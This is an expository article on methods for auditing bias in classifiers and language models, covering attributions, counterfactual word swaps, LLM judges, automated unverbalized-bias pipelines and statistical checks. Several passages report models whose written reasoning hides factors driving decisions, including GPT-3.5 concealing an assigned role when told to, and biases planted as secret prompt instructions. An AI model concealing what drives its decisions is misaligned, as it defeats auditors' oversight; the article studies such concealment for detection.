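The best correlation on Qwen3-4B, 0.32, explains only about a tenth of the variation in individual unfairness, but the scores can still be useful for choosing which predictions to review. When the researchers sorted 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions by the strength of the gradient on group names, average individual unfairness was 5.02 points in the top half and 0.09 in the bottom half, so the top half held about 98% of the total.

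The model's confidence may explain some of this. When a model is almost certain, small changes to the text hardly move its probabilities, so both the gradient and individual unfairness tend to be low. A useful check would be to measure how well confidence alone sorts the same predictions.

Wang and colleagues excluded reasoning models and prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. They found that predictions made this way were attributed mostly to the intermediate reasoning and little to the original text. The results may therefore not apply to many of the language models that companies now use.

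### Choosing the fairest classifier

A developer with several candidate classifiers might want to pick the one that relies least on group names. Wang and colleagues tested this approach on seven versions of each fine-tuned model and four ways of prompting each large model. They ranked the versions by average absolute reliance on a validation set, with 500 comments for race and gender and 200 for religion. They compared this ranking with the versions' average individual unfairness on the test set.

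The alternative was to measure individual unfairness directly by swapping the groups in the same validation comments. For the prompted models, this ranked every version correctly. Some explanation methods occasionally did well, but none consistently matched the direct measurement, and none was as good at picking out the fairest version. Explanations also often take more computation, so the researchers advise against using them for this purpose.

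Wang and colleagues suggest that making a model less biased changes how the attribution method scores its words. A score of 0.10 may then mean different things in the original and new models. Comparisons within each model still work, which would explain why the same scores could pick out biased predictions. Comprehensiveness has a similar problem when compared between classifiers without rescaling.

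Neither approach predicted group disparity better than chance. A developer who cares about differences in error rates would have to measure those separately.

### Whether a more faithful explanation is better at finding bias

Wang and colleagues found no clear link between how well explanation methods score on faithfulness and how well they find bias, though we would expect one if audits depend on faithful explanations. On BERT, DecompX had the highest comprehensiveness (16.08) but a fairness correlation of only 0.40. The highest fairness correlation (0.66) came from strength-only occlusion, which had nearly the lowest comprehensiveness (0.79).

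They give two reasons. Comprehensiveness depends on the scores of all the words in a text, while the fairness correlation uses only the words that name a group. Comprehensiveness also masks words, while individual unfairness swaps one group for another. They advise against choosing an explanation method for a bias audit based only on faithfulness scores.

That advice seems right, but the contrast between those two methods exaggerates the problem. Ordinary occlusion computes the same scores as strength-only occlusion but keeps their signs. It had the second-highest comprehensiveness on BERT (13.16) and a fairness correlation of 0.62. Dropping the signs moves words that count against the prediction towards the top of the ranking. Deleting those words raises the probability and cancels out much of the drop from the others. Strength-only occlusion's low score of 0.79 therefore comes from how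 the test uses the ranking, and doesn't mean that occlusion mismeasured the effects of individual words.

"No clear link" also isn't strong evidence of no link. Across the 15 methods tested on each model, the published comprehensiveness scores correlate with the fairness correlation scores at about 0.19 for BERT and 0.47 for Qwen3-4B. With so few methods, neither figure is distinguishable from zero, but the data are compatible with a fairly strong relationship.

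The fairness correlation is also a test of faithfulness, but a narrower one. It checks whether the score an explanation gives to a group name tracks how the classifier's output changes when the group changes. Gradients that keep their direction fail this test on BERT, so they are unfaithful in the respect that matters most to a bias auditor. An audit still needs faithful explanations, but comprehensiveness over the whole text is a poor test of the kind of faithfulness it needs.

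An auditor can find out which explanation method works on a classifier only by swapping groups in a sample of texts, and swapping already measures the unfairness. Explanations don't necessarily save computation afterwards, either. Masking the group name, as occlusion does, takes one extra run of the classifier, and so does swapping "black" for "white". Explanations are more useful when a swap would produce nonsense, such as a comment about Ramadan with "Christian" in place of "Muslim".

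In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) asked whether making a classifier fairer also improves its explanations. They trained RoBERTa to recognise five medical professions from biographies and to predict which human right a state had violated in a court case. They compared ordinary training with five methods meant to improve fairness and three that build in rationales.

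On the biographies, the method with the smallest performance gap between men and women had a gap of 1.0 point, compared with 2.0 for ordinary training. Its faithfulness score was the same as that of ordinary training (88.5), and its explanations agreed slightly less with human ones. All three methods with built-in rationales had lower faithfulness scores than ordinary training, and two had wider gender gaps. Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and explainability are independent.

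The evidence for this is limited, because the five fairness methods had similar faithfulness scores, between 87.3 and 88.5. The researchers also computed these scores by running every model's highlighted words through one separate, larger classifier. This gave them a common standard, but it tests whether the words are informative to another model, not whether the original model used them.

Another of their experiments shows more directly that explanations can reveal a bias. They removed the biographies of all male nurses and psychologists, and of all female surgeons, dentists and physicians, from the training data. The resulting classifier had an F1 score of zero on male nurses. Attributions helped explain this score by showing that "she", "her" and "mrs." counted towards "nurse" for women, while "he" counted against it for men. Replacing gendered words with neutral ones raised the F1 score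 for male nurses to 61.5, while three other fairness methods left it at zero. However, the low scores on male nurses would have exposed a bias this extreme without any explanation.

### Asking a language model to judge

A language model could also replace the human reader. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B's answers to the 4,000 comments about race to two judges, Qwen3-4B itself and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, and asked whether bias or stereotypes had influenced each answer. In a second test, each judge chose five or ten words as the most influential for each answer, and software flagged the answer if any of those words named a racial group.

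| Judge | Predictions flagged | Average individual unfairness, flagged | Average individual unfairness, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct question | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient, strength only | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

When asked directly, Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 predictions, and these were much fairer on average than the ones it passed. GPT-OSS-120B did better. It flagged 399 predictions, a tenth of the total, and these accounted for about 17% of the total individual unfairness. They were still less unfair on average than the half of the predictions with the strongest gradients.

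The comparison favours gradients because the judges saw only the comment and the answer. They couldn't see how the probability would change with a different group, so they had to guess from the wording. Both judges are weak by the standards of late 2026, and Qwen3-4B is tiny. The larger judge was much better at the direct question, so the results may not hold for today's best models.

Two newer studies show other problems with language models as judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 kinds of bias, such as being swayed by the length of an answer, and found that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model from early 2025, was highly susceptible to several. *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (2026) examines social bias in how models judge biased content, including their assumptions about what sort of person would accept or reject it.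 A judge with such assumptions could add its own prejudice to an audit. But neither study had judges look for a classifier's unfair predictions, so they don't show whether a stronger judge would now outperform the gradient.

### Classifiers trained to rely less on group names

People can manipulate explanations to hide a classifier's bias. Training could also hide bias unintentionally if it lowers the attribution scores of group names without removing the bias. Wang and colleagues studied this using versions of BERT trained with a penalty for high attribution scores on group names.

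The penalty did reduce some biases. With one version based on integrated gradients, the racial disparity in false negatives fell from 8.85 to 2.14 points, and accuracy fell by only one point. But when the researchers tuned the penalty to reduce the disparity in accuracy, that disparity rose from 1.63 to 3.34 points.

The researchers then tested whether explanations still revealed the remaining unfair predictions. Occlusion and most of the strength-only gradient methods worked about as well as before, and sometimes better. Attention became much less reliable, especially when the penalty was also based on attention. Integrated gradients got worse after penalties based on gradients. An auditor who doesn't know how a classifier was trained would therefore be safer using occlusion than attention, even though the two did equally well on the original BERT.

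This is reassuring about ordinary attempts to reduce bias, but less so about deception. The researchers chose the penalty's strength to balance fairness and accuracy, not to fool an auditor, and they warn that their findings may not hold under deliberate manipulation.

### Bias carried by other words

Sensitive token reliance also depends on a list of group names, and no list is complete. Wang and colleagues tested a gender list containing only the pronouns "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her". They still measured unfairness with 222 words per gender, and the explanations detected bias almost as well as before. But pronouns are unusually common, and a short list for religion might miss related words such as "Islam", which Hartmann and colleagues suspected of causing bias.

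*Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations* calls this indirect bias and gives the example "people who bomb are not always the follower of quran". A classifier that has learned not to rely on "Muslim" might still label the sentence hateful because of "quran", when it should have paid attention to "not" and "always".

The paper proposes a way to find such words without a list. A second model learns to predict the protected attribute, such as religion, from the same texts. Software adds up the attention that each model gives to every token, and selects the top $k$% from each. If $T_f$ is the classifier's selection and $T_g$ the second model's, their overlap is

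$$J = \frac{|T_f \cap T_g|}{|T_f \cup T_g|}$$

If the classifier's top two words are "bomb" and "quran", and the second model's are "quran" and "follower", the two lists share one of three distinct words, so the overlap is 0.33. The software repeats this for different values of $k$ and uses the area under the resulting curve as its measure of indirect bias.

The measure needs a baseline, because some overlap happens by chance. If $k$ runs from 0 to 100%, two unrelated rankings of a long text would have an area of about 0.39. The measure also relies on attention, which was among the least robust methods in the experiments with retrained versions of BERT. A shared word isn't always evidence of bias. For example, a religious slur is good evidence both for the model that identifies the religion and for the model that detects hateful comments.

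## Automated bias audits that change the input

An auditor can test for bias without using explanations by swapping the group named in each text and counting how often the model's decision changes. Balkır and colleagues use the term counterfactual token fairness for the standard that such a swap should make no difference. An unfaithful explanation can't distort the count, but the auditor still has to choose what to change and avoid altering anything else that matters.

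### Templates and name swaps

Researchers first ran these audits with lists they wrote by hand. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) wrote 11 sentence templates and filled them with names and phrases such as "my mom" and "my dad" to make 8,640 sentences. They ran these through 219 entries to a competition for software that rates the strength of emotion in tweets from 0 to 1. More than 75% of the entries gave consistently higher scores to one gender or race. Most of them rated sentences with African American names as angrier, sadder and more fearful. The average differences were below 0.03, although one pair of sentences differed by 0.34.

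The systems with no consistent gender bias may still have responded to gender. On all four emotions tested, their scores for matching sentences differed by nearly twice the average amount, but the differences went in both directions and cancelled out.

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, used real online comments instead of templates and replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial public figures. Their toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. Putting in a name could change the label of roughly 10% to 40% of the comments the model called toxic, depending on the threshold. The test assumes that names shouldn't affect the score, which is usually but not always reasonable. The paper's counterexample is that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi"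 should get very different scores.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a set of 3,728 short texts with known labels, informed by interviews with staff at organisations that deal with online hate. Many come from templates that name one of seven groups. One BERT classifier got 35% of the template texts right when they named women, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups. Perspective API showed no such gap, getting about 80% right for every group, but it correctly classified only 4% of statements like "No [group] deserves to die" as non-hateful.

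All three audits cover only the biases their authors listed. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score shows only the absence of a particular weakness, and their interviewees pointed out that their list omitted abuse aimed specifically at Black women.

### Letting a language model write the list

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the choice of what to change as well as the testing. They looked for unverbalized biases, which are factors that shift a model's decisions but that its written reasoning rarely cites as a reason. Their procedure has six steps:

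1. Software sorts the inputs, such as loan applications, into 10 clusters of similar texts and picks three from each.
2. A language model reads these 30 texts and proposes concepts that might sway a biased decision-maker, such as religion or tone. It doesn't see the audited model's answers. For each concept, it writes one instruction for adding the concept to a text and another for removing it.
3. A second language model follows these instructions to write two versions of each input.
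4. A third language model rates up to 100 pairs per concept for whether anything else relevant has changed. A concept stays in the audit only if at least 75% of its pairs pass.
5. The audited model answers the original inputs and gives its reasoning. Another language model reads the reasoning, and the software drops any concept cited as a reason more than 30% of the time.
6. The audited model decides on both versions of 200 inputs, then on more at each later stage. After each stage, the software drops concepts that the model cites in more than 30% of the cases where its decision flipped. It tests the others for statistical significance and stops early if a result is already clear.

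The language models proposed 647 concepts over three tasks. Removing duplicates left 556, and the check on the pairs removed another 235.

### Counting the decisions that flip

The statistical test is McNemar's, which suits yes-or-no decisions on matched pairs. Let $n_+$ be the number of pairs where the model accepts only the version with the concept, $n_-$ the number where it accepts only the other version, and $N$ the number of all pairs. The effect and the test statistic are

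$$\Delta = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{N} \qquad\qquad \chi^2 = \frac{(n_+ - n_-)^2}{n_+ + n_-}$$

Suppose that in 2,500 pairs, 160 decisions flip in favour of a concept and 100 flip against it. The effect is (160 − 100)/2,500 = 0.024, so the concept raises the acceptance rate by 2.4 percentage points. The statistic is (160 − 100)²/(160 + 100), or about 13.8. If the concept made no difference, the probability of a statistic at least this large would be about 0.0002.

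An auditor who tests 40 concepts at the usual threshold of 0.05 should expect about two false alarms even if none of the concepts matters. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of concepts, which gives 0.05/40 = 0.00125. The invented result is still significant at this threshold. The religion effect in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions was larger, at 0.037. In 2,500 pairs, that is about 93 extra approvals for minority religions, compared with 60 in the invented example. The probability of such a result by chance was about 0.0000009.

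The statistic excludes the 2,240 pairs in which the decision stayed the same, and depends on how unevenly the flips split between the two directions. If 1,060 decisions had flipped in favour and 1,000 against, the effect would still be 0.024, but the statistic would be only 1.7 and the result could easily be due to chance.

Checking the results after every stage makes a false alarm more likely, so the early thresholds are much stricter. Halfway through the invented audit, the threshold would be about 0.000005. If 80 decisions had flipped in favour by then and 50 against, the probability would be 0.009, which is above the threshold, so testing would continue. The software also abandons a concept when its simulated chance of ever becoming significant is below 1%. Stopping early cut the total cost by about a third.

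Testing more concepts makes each one harder to detect. In a separate audit of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, Arcuschin and colleagues tested 281 concepts, which lowered the significance threshold to 0.00018. The model approved women's loans 2.2 percentage points more often, but the p-value of 0.003 was too high to count as significant, though it would have been low enough in an audit of 16 concepts.

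### What the audit found

The main study covered seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. The models decided whether to interview job applicants, approve loans and admit students. The audit produced 52 findings, with effects ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaging 3.4. Many of the findings overlap because the language model had proposed several ways to test the same bias, such as changing pronouns or first names. The table gives a selection.

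| Task | Model | Version the model favoured | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Claude Sonnet 4 | Woman | 5.1 |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Black applicant | 5.1 |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Fluent in Spanish | 4.0 |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Ethnic minority | 6.0 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Flawless English | 4.8 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | 4.4 |
| Admissions | QwQ-32B | Woman | 6.0 |
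| Admissions | Gemma 3 12B | Name that doesn't sound White | 5.8 |

Every gender bias that Arcuschin and colleagues found favoured women, and every racial bias favoured minorities. They suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for the opposite biases, but they have no direct evidence for this. Their hiring task used a single job description, so they can't say whether the models would favour women for every kind of job.

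Researchers working by hand had already found the gender and race biases in hiring. The preferences for Spanish, flawless English and formal writing were new, and are the best evidence that the method can find biases nobody had listed. These preferences mostly didn't appear in the other tasks, so an auditor couldn't simply add them to a standard checklist.

The study cost $5,043 in language model fees, or about $97 per finding. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that a new audit with 1,000 inputs and 100 concepts would cost $80 to $200 to prepare, plus $10 to $350 for each model audited. That is much cheaper than paying people for the weeks of reading a manual review takes, though someone still has to decide which findings are unfair.

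The published confidence intervals make the findings look less certain than they are. A third of the intervals include zero, even though every finding passed McNemar's test. The method used to compute them treats the two sets of decisions as unrelated samples, which loses the precision gained from matched pairs. If the model in the invented example accepts about half of all applicants, this method gives an interval from −0.4 to 5.2 points, while one that accounts for the pairing gives 1.1 to 3.7.

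However, the audit may exaggerate the sizes of the effects. The researchers estimate that a true effect usually has to be 4 or 5 points for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A weaker bias is more likely to pass the audit's strict thresholds when chance makes it look stronger. Arcuschin and colleagues call their effects lower bounds because the thresholds exclude borderline cases. The thresholds do cause the audit to miss some biases, but they also tend to inflate the estimates for those it finds.

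### Comparing influence with stated reasons

An audit that measures a concept's influence and also checks the stated reasons tests the model and its explanations at the same time. Matton and colleagues made a similar comparison for individual questions. There are four possible results:

| | Reasoning cites the concept | Reasoning doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| **Decisions shift** | An influence the model admits | An unverbalized bias |
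| **Decisions don't shift** | A stated reason with no measurable effect | No sign of a problem |

The pipeline reports only concepts that influence the model's decisions but that the model doesn't often cite. It drops often-cited concepts before measuring their influence, so it can't show whether the reasons a model gives affect its decisions. To test the explanations fully, an auditor would have to keep those concepts in, which would make the audit more expensive.

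An audit that reports only unverbalized biases can leave out the largest effects. In hiring, flawless English raised one model's acceptance rate by 21.5 percentage points, but the model's reasoning cited language in 79% of cases, so the effect didn't count as an unverbalized bias. Grok 4.1 Fast had no unverbalized biases in admissions, largely because it often mentioned race. For one racial concept, it did so in 67.5% of its answers to the original applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. These mentions are useful to an auditor, but they don't make Grok's decisions fair.

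Another problem is that the audit counts a model as citing a concept even if the model dismisses it as "not a factor". If a model wrote that religion was irrelevant but changed its decision when the religion changed, its explanation would be false, but the audit could drop the case because it treats the influence of religion as openly acknowledged. Grok sometimes made statements like this about applicants' backgrounds in the loan task.

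The models' reasoning mentioned most of the concepts that influenced their decisions. QwQ-32B mentioned 96 of the 99 concepts that significantly affected its loan decisions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which shares its base model but lacks the reasoning training, mentioned 104 of 107. The reasoning training apparently made little difference to how often the models mentioned these influences.

A model can also hide an influence when told to. Arcuschin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer a political questionnaire as a Republican, which raised its rate of agreement with the statements by 19 points. Its reasoning mentioned the role 18% of the time. When they told it to conceal the role, the effect was 23 points and the reasoning never mentioned the role. Comparing the model's answers with and without the role revealed this influence, which someone reading only the reasoning would have missed.

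One pair of loan applications was for a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the application that listed him as Caucasian because the income looked suspiciously high for a janitor. It praised the income and approved the loan when he was listed as African American.

But a single pair like this proves little, because the models' answers are partly random and each version got only one answer. A model might have given different decisions on two identical applications. In the invented audit, if the 100 flips against the concept are all chance, about 100 of the 160 flips in its favour are probably chance too, and the concept caused only about 60.

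Chance flips also affect the 30% rule for citing a concept. Suppose the concept caused 60 of 260 flips and the rest happened by chance. If the model cites the concept in exactly those 60 cases, its citation rate is only 23%, and the audit wrongly reports an unverbalized bias. The auditor could run some of the texts twice without changing them to estimate how many flips happen by chance, then adjust the rule.

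### How well the automated raters did

The audit depends on language models to propose concepts, edit texts, check the edits and read the reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues tested the last step by having two of the researchers label whether the reasoning in 100 answers cited a concept. GPT-5-mini, the model used in the pipeline, matched their joint verdict on 84% of the answers, and the best alternatives matched it on 90%. GPT-5-mini wrongly marked a concept as cited more often than it missed a citation, so its mistakes hide real findings more often than they create false ones.

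The evidence on the edits is weaker. One researcher rated 75 pairs on the same five-point scale as the language model, and the two ratings were within a point of each other 80% of the time. Random ratings would be that close about 52% of the time. A one-point difference can also decide whether a pair passes, since a 4 passes and a 3 fails.

The researchers then planted biases in Gemma 3 27B by adding instructions to its prompt. The pipeline found 34 of 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 that the model was told to state openly. It missed the other six because GPT-5-mini mistook related words in the reasoning for citations. The planted biases were far stronger than the 3-point effects in the main study, because the researchers had told the model to always approve one kind of applicant and always reject the other. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many weak biases the pipeline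 would miss.

Repeating the audit shows how much its findings vary. In five runs on Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions, the pipeline found a gender bias every time, biases for good English and formal tone four times each, and a bias for ethnic minorities only twice. Each bias had the same direction in every run that found it, but an auditor who ran the pipeline once could easily have missed the bias for ethnic minorities.

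Rewriting the edits can also change the size of an effect. In a hiring experiment with the same model, three sets of edits for one gender concept gave effects of 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points. The effects for most of the other concepts varied less.

### Where changing the input falls short

Some concepts are almost impossible to change alone. One proposed test of age bias added twenty years of earlier jobs to a résumé, which also made the applicant more experienced. A test of school prestige replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with a two-year degree from a community college, which also lowered the level of the degree. The check on the edits removed both concepts, along with 165 others related to hiring. Removing them was right, but it means the audit can't show whether the models were biased on those concepts. Readers could easily mistake the missing results for evidence that the models were unbiased.

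Spanish fluency passed the check, but it is a skill that also suggests an ethnic background. To separate the two, Arcuschin and colleagues compared Spanish with French, German and Mandarin. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points in four models, while French and German had little consistent effect. Mandarin had a clear effect in only one model. This fits a preference related to ethnicity better than a general preference for multilingual people. However, each comparison used only 200 pairs, and none of the effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests. QwQ-32B, the model in which the researchers had found the bias, wasn't among the four.

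Edited texts can also be unrealistic. The loan data included an applicant named Miguel Garcia whom the editing model had made Hindu, and the janitor with the large income wanted $115,486 for a motorcycle. A model may react to such odd combinations, so its behaviour on these applications may be weak evidence of how it treats ordinary ones. Prabhakaran and colleagues partly avoided this problem by starting from real comments, but their method only works for changes as simple as replacing a pronoun with a name.

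Counting yes-or-no decisions also misses changes in score that don't cross the threshold, as with the comment about the annoying neighbour at a threshold of 0.5. Opposite biases can cancel out in a combined test, as they would if a model favoured women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs to the same extent. An auditor who suspects this should test the groups of jobs separately.

Replacing a word also tests less than counterfactual fairness requires. Balkır and colleagues explain that a decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Someone who had grown up in another group might have gone to a different school or written in a different dialect, and replacing one word doesn't account for these differences. Balkır and colleagues also point out that it is much easier to tell which group a text is about than which group its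 author belongs to. Word swaps therefore reveal little about whether a classifier is biased against a dialect.

A flipped decision also doesn't show why the classifier changed its answer. Röttger and colleagues could infer that training data mattered, because two BERT classifiers with the same design but different data had different weaknesses. They couldn't identify which examples were responsible. An attribution might help here by showing a developer which words the classifier uses differently in the two versions of the text.

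The language model proposes the concepts, so nobody has to write the list, but Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the pipeline can't test a bias that the model doesn't propose. Users can add their own concepts, which seems sensible for any group that the law protects.

### Pooling audits among several auditors

A single auditor may not have enough suitable texts, because job applications and medical records are private and each employer or hospital sees only its own. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* proposes that several auditors of the same model work together, and *P2NIA* (2025) has the platform cooperate with the auditor while keeping its data private.

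*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for auditors to pool their results without sharing any texts. The audit measures demographic parity, the difference between two groups in how often the model gives a particular decision, and doesn't edit the texts. In one test, a small Qwen model flagged as toxic 20.8% of comments that mentioned Christians and 43.6% of those that mentioned Muslims.

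Each auditor shares only four numbers: how many texts it tested for each of the two groups, and how many of those the model flagged. The auditors then add up the counts, which can give a very different answer from averaging their separate results. Suppose one auditor tests comments from a hostile forum, 90 about Muslims and 10 about Christians, and the model flags half of each. Another tests comments from a friendlier forum, 10 about Muslims and 90 about Christians, and the model flags a tenth of each. Neither auditor finds a gap, but in the combined counts the model has flagged 46 of 100 comments about Muslims and 14 of 100 about Christians, a gap of 32 points.

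The pooled figure is the correct demographic parity for all 200 comments. But the gap comes from the forums, and changing "Muslim" to "Christian" in these comments might not change any decisions. Auditors could pool the results of edited pairs instead to tell whether a gap comes from the forums or from the word itself. McNemar's test needs only the number of flips in each direction, so they could add up these counts in the same way, though Biswas and colleagues didn't try this.

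Pooling creates an opportunity for cheating, because nobody can check another auditor's counts. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones who invented their numbers could make the Qwen model look fair. Biswas and colleagues therefore split the audit into rounds and compare each auditor's new counts with that auditor's earlier ones. If the new counts are $S$ standard deviations away from what the earlier ones predict, they get a weight of

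$$w = \frac{1}{(1+S)^2}$$

so counts that are three standard deviations off have a sixteenth of the normal influence. This doesn't penalise an honest auditor for having unusual texts, as long as the texts stay unusual in the same way.

In tests on biographies, 1 to 19 dishonest auditors worked alongside 20 honest ones. The dishonest auditors made an unfair model pass as fair in 97% of audits without a defence and in 3% with it. The defence was weakest when the model was only slightly unfair and nearly half of the auditors were dishonest. In that case, the dishonest auditors succeeded 20% of the time.

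The simulated cheats kept adjusting their numbers to cancel out the honest ones, which is the behaviour the defence is designed to detect. Biswas and colleagues accept that a consistent cheat could evade this kind of check, but argue that such a cheat could not respond to the other auditors. That may not matter much to a cheat working with the model's provider, because they could know the true gap in advance and report the same false rates in every round.

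## Checking an automated audit, and what people still have to decide

An automated audit can miss a bias or report one that doesn't exist, and its results alone don't show how often either happens. An auditor can estimate both error rates by running the audit on a model with a known bias and having people check samples of its results.

### Planting a known bias

Researchers test explanations by planting shortcuts in classifiers, and they can test a whole audit the same way. Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases by adding instructions to a model's prompt. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, instead fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to answer medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. They trained the copies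 only on answers, so that any reasoning the copies wrote later would resemble the original model's.

An auditing agent running on the language model Gemma 4 31B then examined the 163 copies that reliably showed their bias. For each copy, it started with ten answers, three of them to questions that triggered the bias. It could then send the copy its own questions before describing any bias it had found. Another model scored the description from 1 to 5.

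The agent did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias. The copies' reasoning openly used the patient's race in 79% of biased answers, compared with 44% for gender and 9% for age. Across all the copies, the agent tended to score higher when the reasoning revealed the bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). An auditor who planted only the race bias would therefore greatly overestimate how well the agent finds hidden biases.

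The way the researchers planted a bias also affected how easy it was to find. Copies with the race bias revealed more of it if they had kept more of the original model's medical accuracy, while copies with the gender bias revealed less of it if they had stayed better at ordinary conversation. To keep the copies realistic, the researchers suggest averaging the biased copy's weights with the original's:

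$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{biased}}$$

For one copy with the age bias, setting $q$ to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before and brought the copy's other behaviour closer to the original's. The bias weakened noticeably only when $q$ was 0.6 or less. An auditor could lower $q$ in steps to make a series of weaker biases and find the weakest one that the audit still detects.

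All 163 copies were biased, so the experiment didn't measure false alarms, which can be common. *Distill to Detect* (2026) describes audits of models with a planted preference, such as one for owls. In about 25% of sessions, the auditing software reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy that nobody had planted. If sessions are independent, an auditor who runs five and accepts anything reported at least once has a 76% chance of accepting this false finding. Requiring three reports out of five cuts the chance to 10%. Auditing the original model also helps, because a recurring finding might be a real tendency that the model already had.

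### Checking samples by hand

The real classifier may have biases quite unlike the planted ones. To estimate the audit's errors on real predictions, people need to check random samples of both the predictions it flagged and the ones it passed. Suppose an audit flags 2,000 of 10,000 predictions, and reviewers check 300:

| | Predictions | Checked | Biased among those checked | Estimated biased in total |
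|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 100 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Not flagged | 8,000 | 200 | 4 | 160 |

The estimated total is 1,360 biased predictions. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are truly biased, and recall is the share of biased predictions that the audit flagged:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{60}{100} = 60\% \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1{,}200}{1{,}200 + 160} \approx 88\%$$

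With two reviewers spending two minutes each, the 300 checks take 20 hours, compared with 667 hours for reading all 10,000 explanations.

The recall figure is much less certain than it looks, because each of the four cases stands for 40 predictions. If the sample had contained two cases instead of four, estimated recall would be 94%, and with seven it would be 81%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied the same problem in searches of legal documents. His recommended method simulates many plausible totals for each pile, given what reviewers found in the samples, and calculates recall for each simulation. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval, which here runs from about 76% to 96%.

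The usual formula, which assumes a symmetrical bell curve, gives 78% to 98%, which is too optimistic. If reviewers find no biased predictions in the unflagged sample, it gives a recall of exactly 100% with no uncertainty, although about 120 biased predictions could easily remain among the 8,000. Webber points out that this flaw gives people who evaluate their own work a reason to check fewer cases. Checking 1,000 unflagged predictions and finding 20 biased ones would narrow the interval to about 83% to 92%, but would take another 53 hours.

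The interval doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes. If they wrongly call 2% of fair predictions biased, they will find about four "biased" predictions in a sample of 200 fair ones, even if the audit missed nothing. Reviewers who see only an explanation are unlikely to be accurate enough. They should also see how the probability changes when the group is swapped, so they can judge whether the swap was a sensible comparison. They shouldn't know which predictions the audit flagged.

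### Combining human and automated labels

An auditor who mainly wants to know how common a bias is can use prediction-powered inference, which combines a few human labels with many automated ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j=L+1}^{L+U} g_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\big(Z_j - \lambda g_j\big)$$

Here people have checked $L$ randomly chosen predictions and left $U$ unchecked. $Z_j$ is 1 if they judged prediction $j$ to be biased, and $g_j$ is 1 if the audit flagged it. The first term uses the audit's results on the unchecked predictions, and the second corrects them using the checked ones. For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is right on average even if the audit is systematically wrong.

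Suppose reviewers check 300 of the 10,000 predictions at random and find 48 biased, or 16%. By chance, 72 of the 300 (24%) are flagged, compared with 19.9% overall, so 16% is probably too high. With $\lambda$ set to 0.58, a good choice for this audit, the estimate is 0.58 × 0.199 + 0.16 − 0.58 × 0.24 ≈ 0.136, or about 1,360 biased predictions, which matches the earlier example. In this case, the method makes the 300 labels about as informative as 540 would be without it.

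*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the same approach can estimate differences between models. A related method from November 2026 also lets the auditor check results as they come in and stop once the estimate is precise enough. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) used it to estimate how many news headlines were misinformation, with three language models as judges. The method needed 616 human labels to reach a set precision, compared with 742 for the best alternative.

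*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) cites an older method from medical screening that reuses error rates measured earlier. The invented audit flags 88.2% of biased predictions and wrongly flags 9.3% of fair ones. If it flags 15% of predictions next month, the estimated share of biased ones is (0.15 − 0.093)/(0.882 − 0.093), or about 7%. The method works only if the error rates stay the same, which is doubtful after any change to the classifier or its users.

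### Audits that work better for some groups or biases

An audit can have good average precision and recall but work badly for one group. Suppose a classifier treats 10% of comments about Christians and 10% of comments about Muslims unfairly. If the audit detects 90% of the unfair cases for Christians and 60% for Muslims, it will report rates of 9% and 6%, and the classifier will seem to treat Muslims better.

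There is some evidence that explanations vary in this way. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations of texts about men and women, using six attribution methods and five language models. The data included pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words, a set of stereotypes, and criminal records converted to text. The researchers scored the explanations on seven measures of faithfulness, simplicity and stability.

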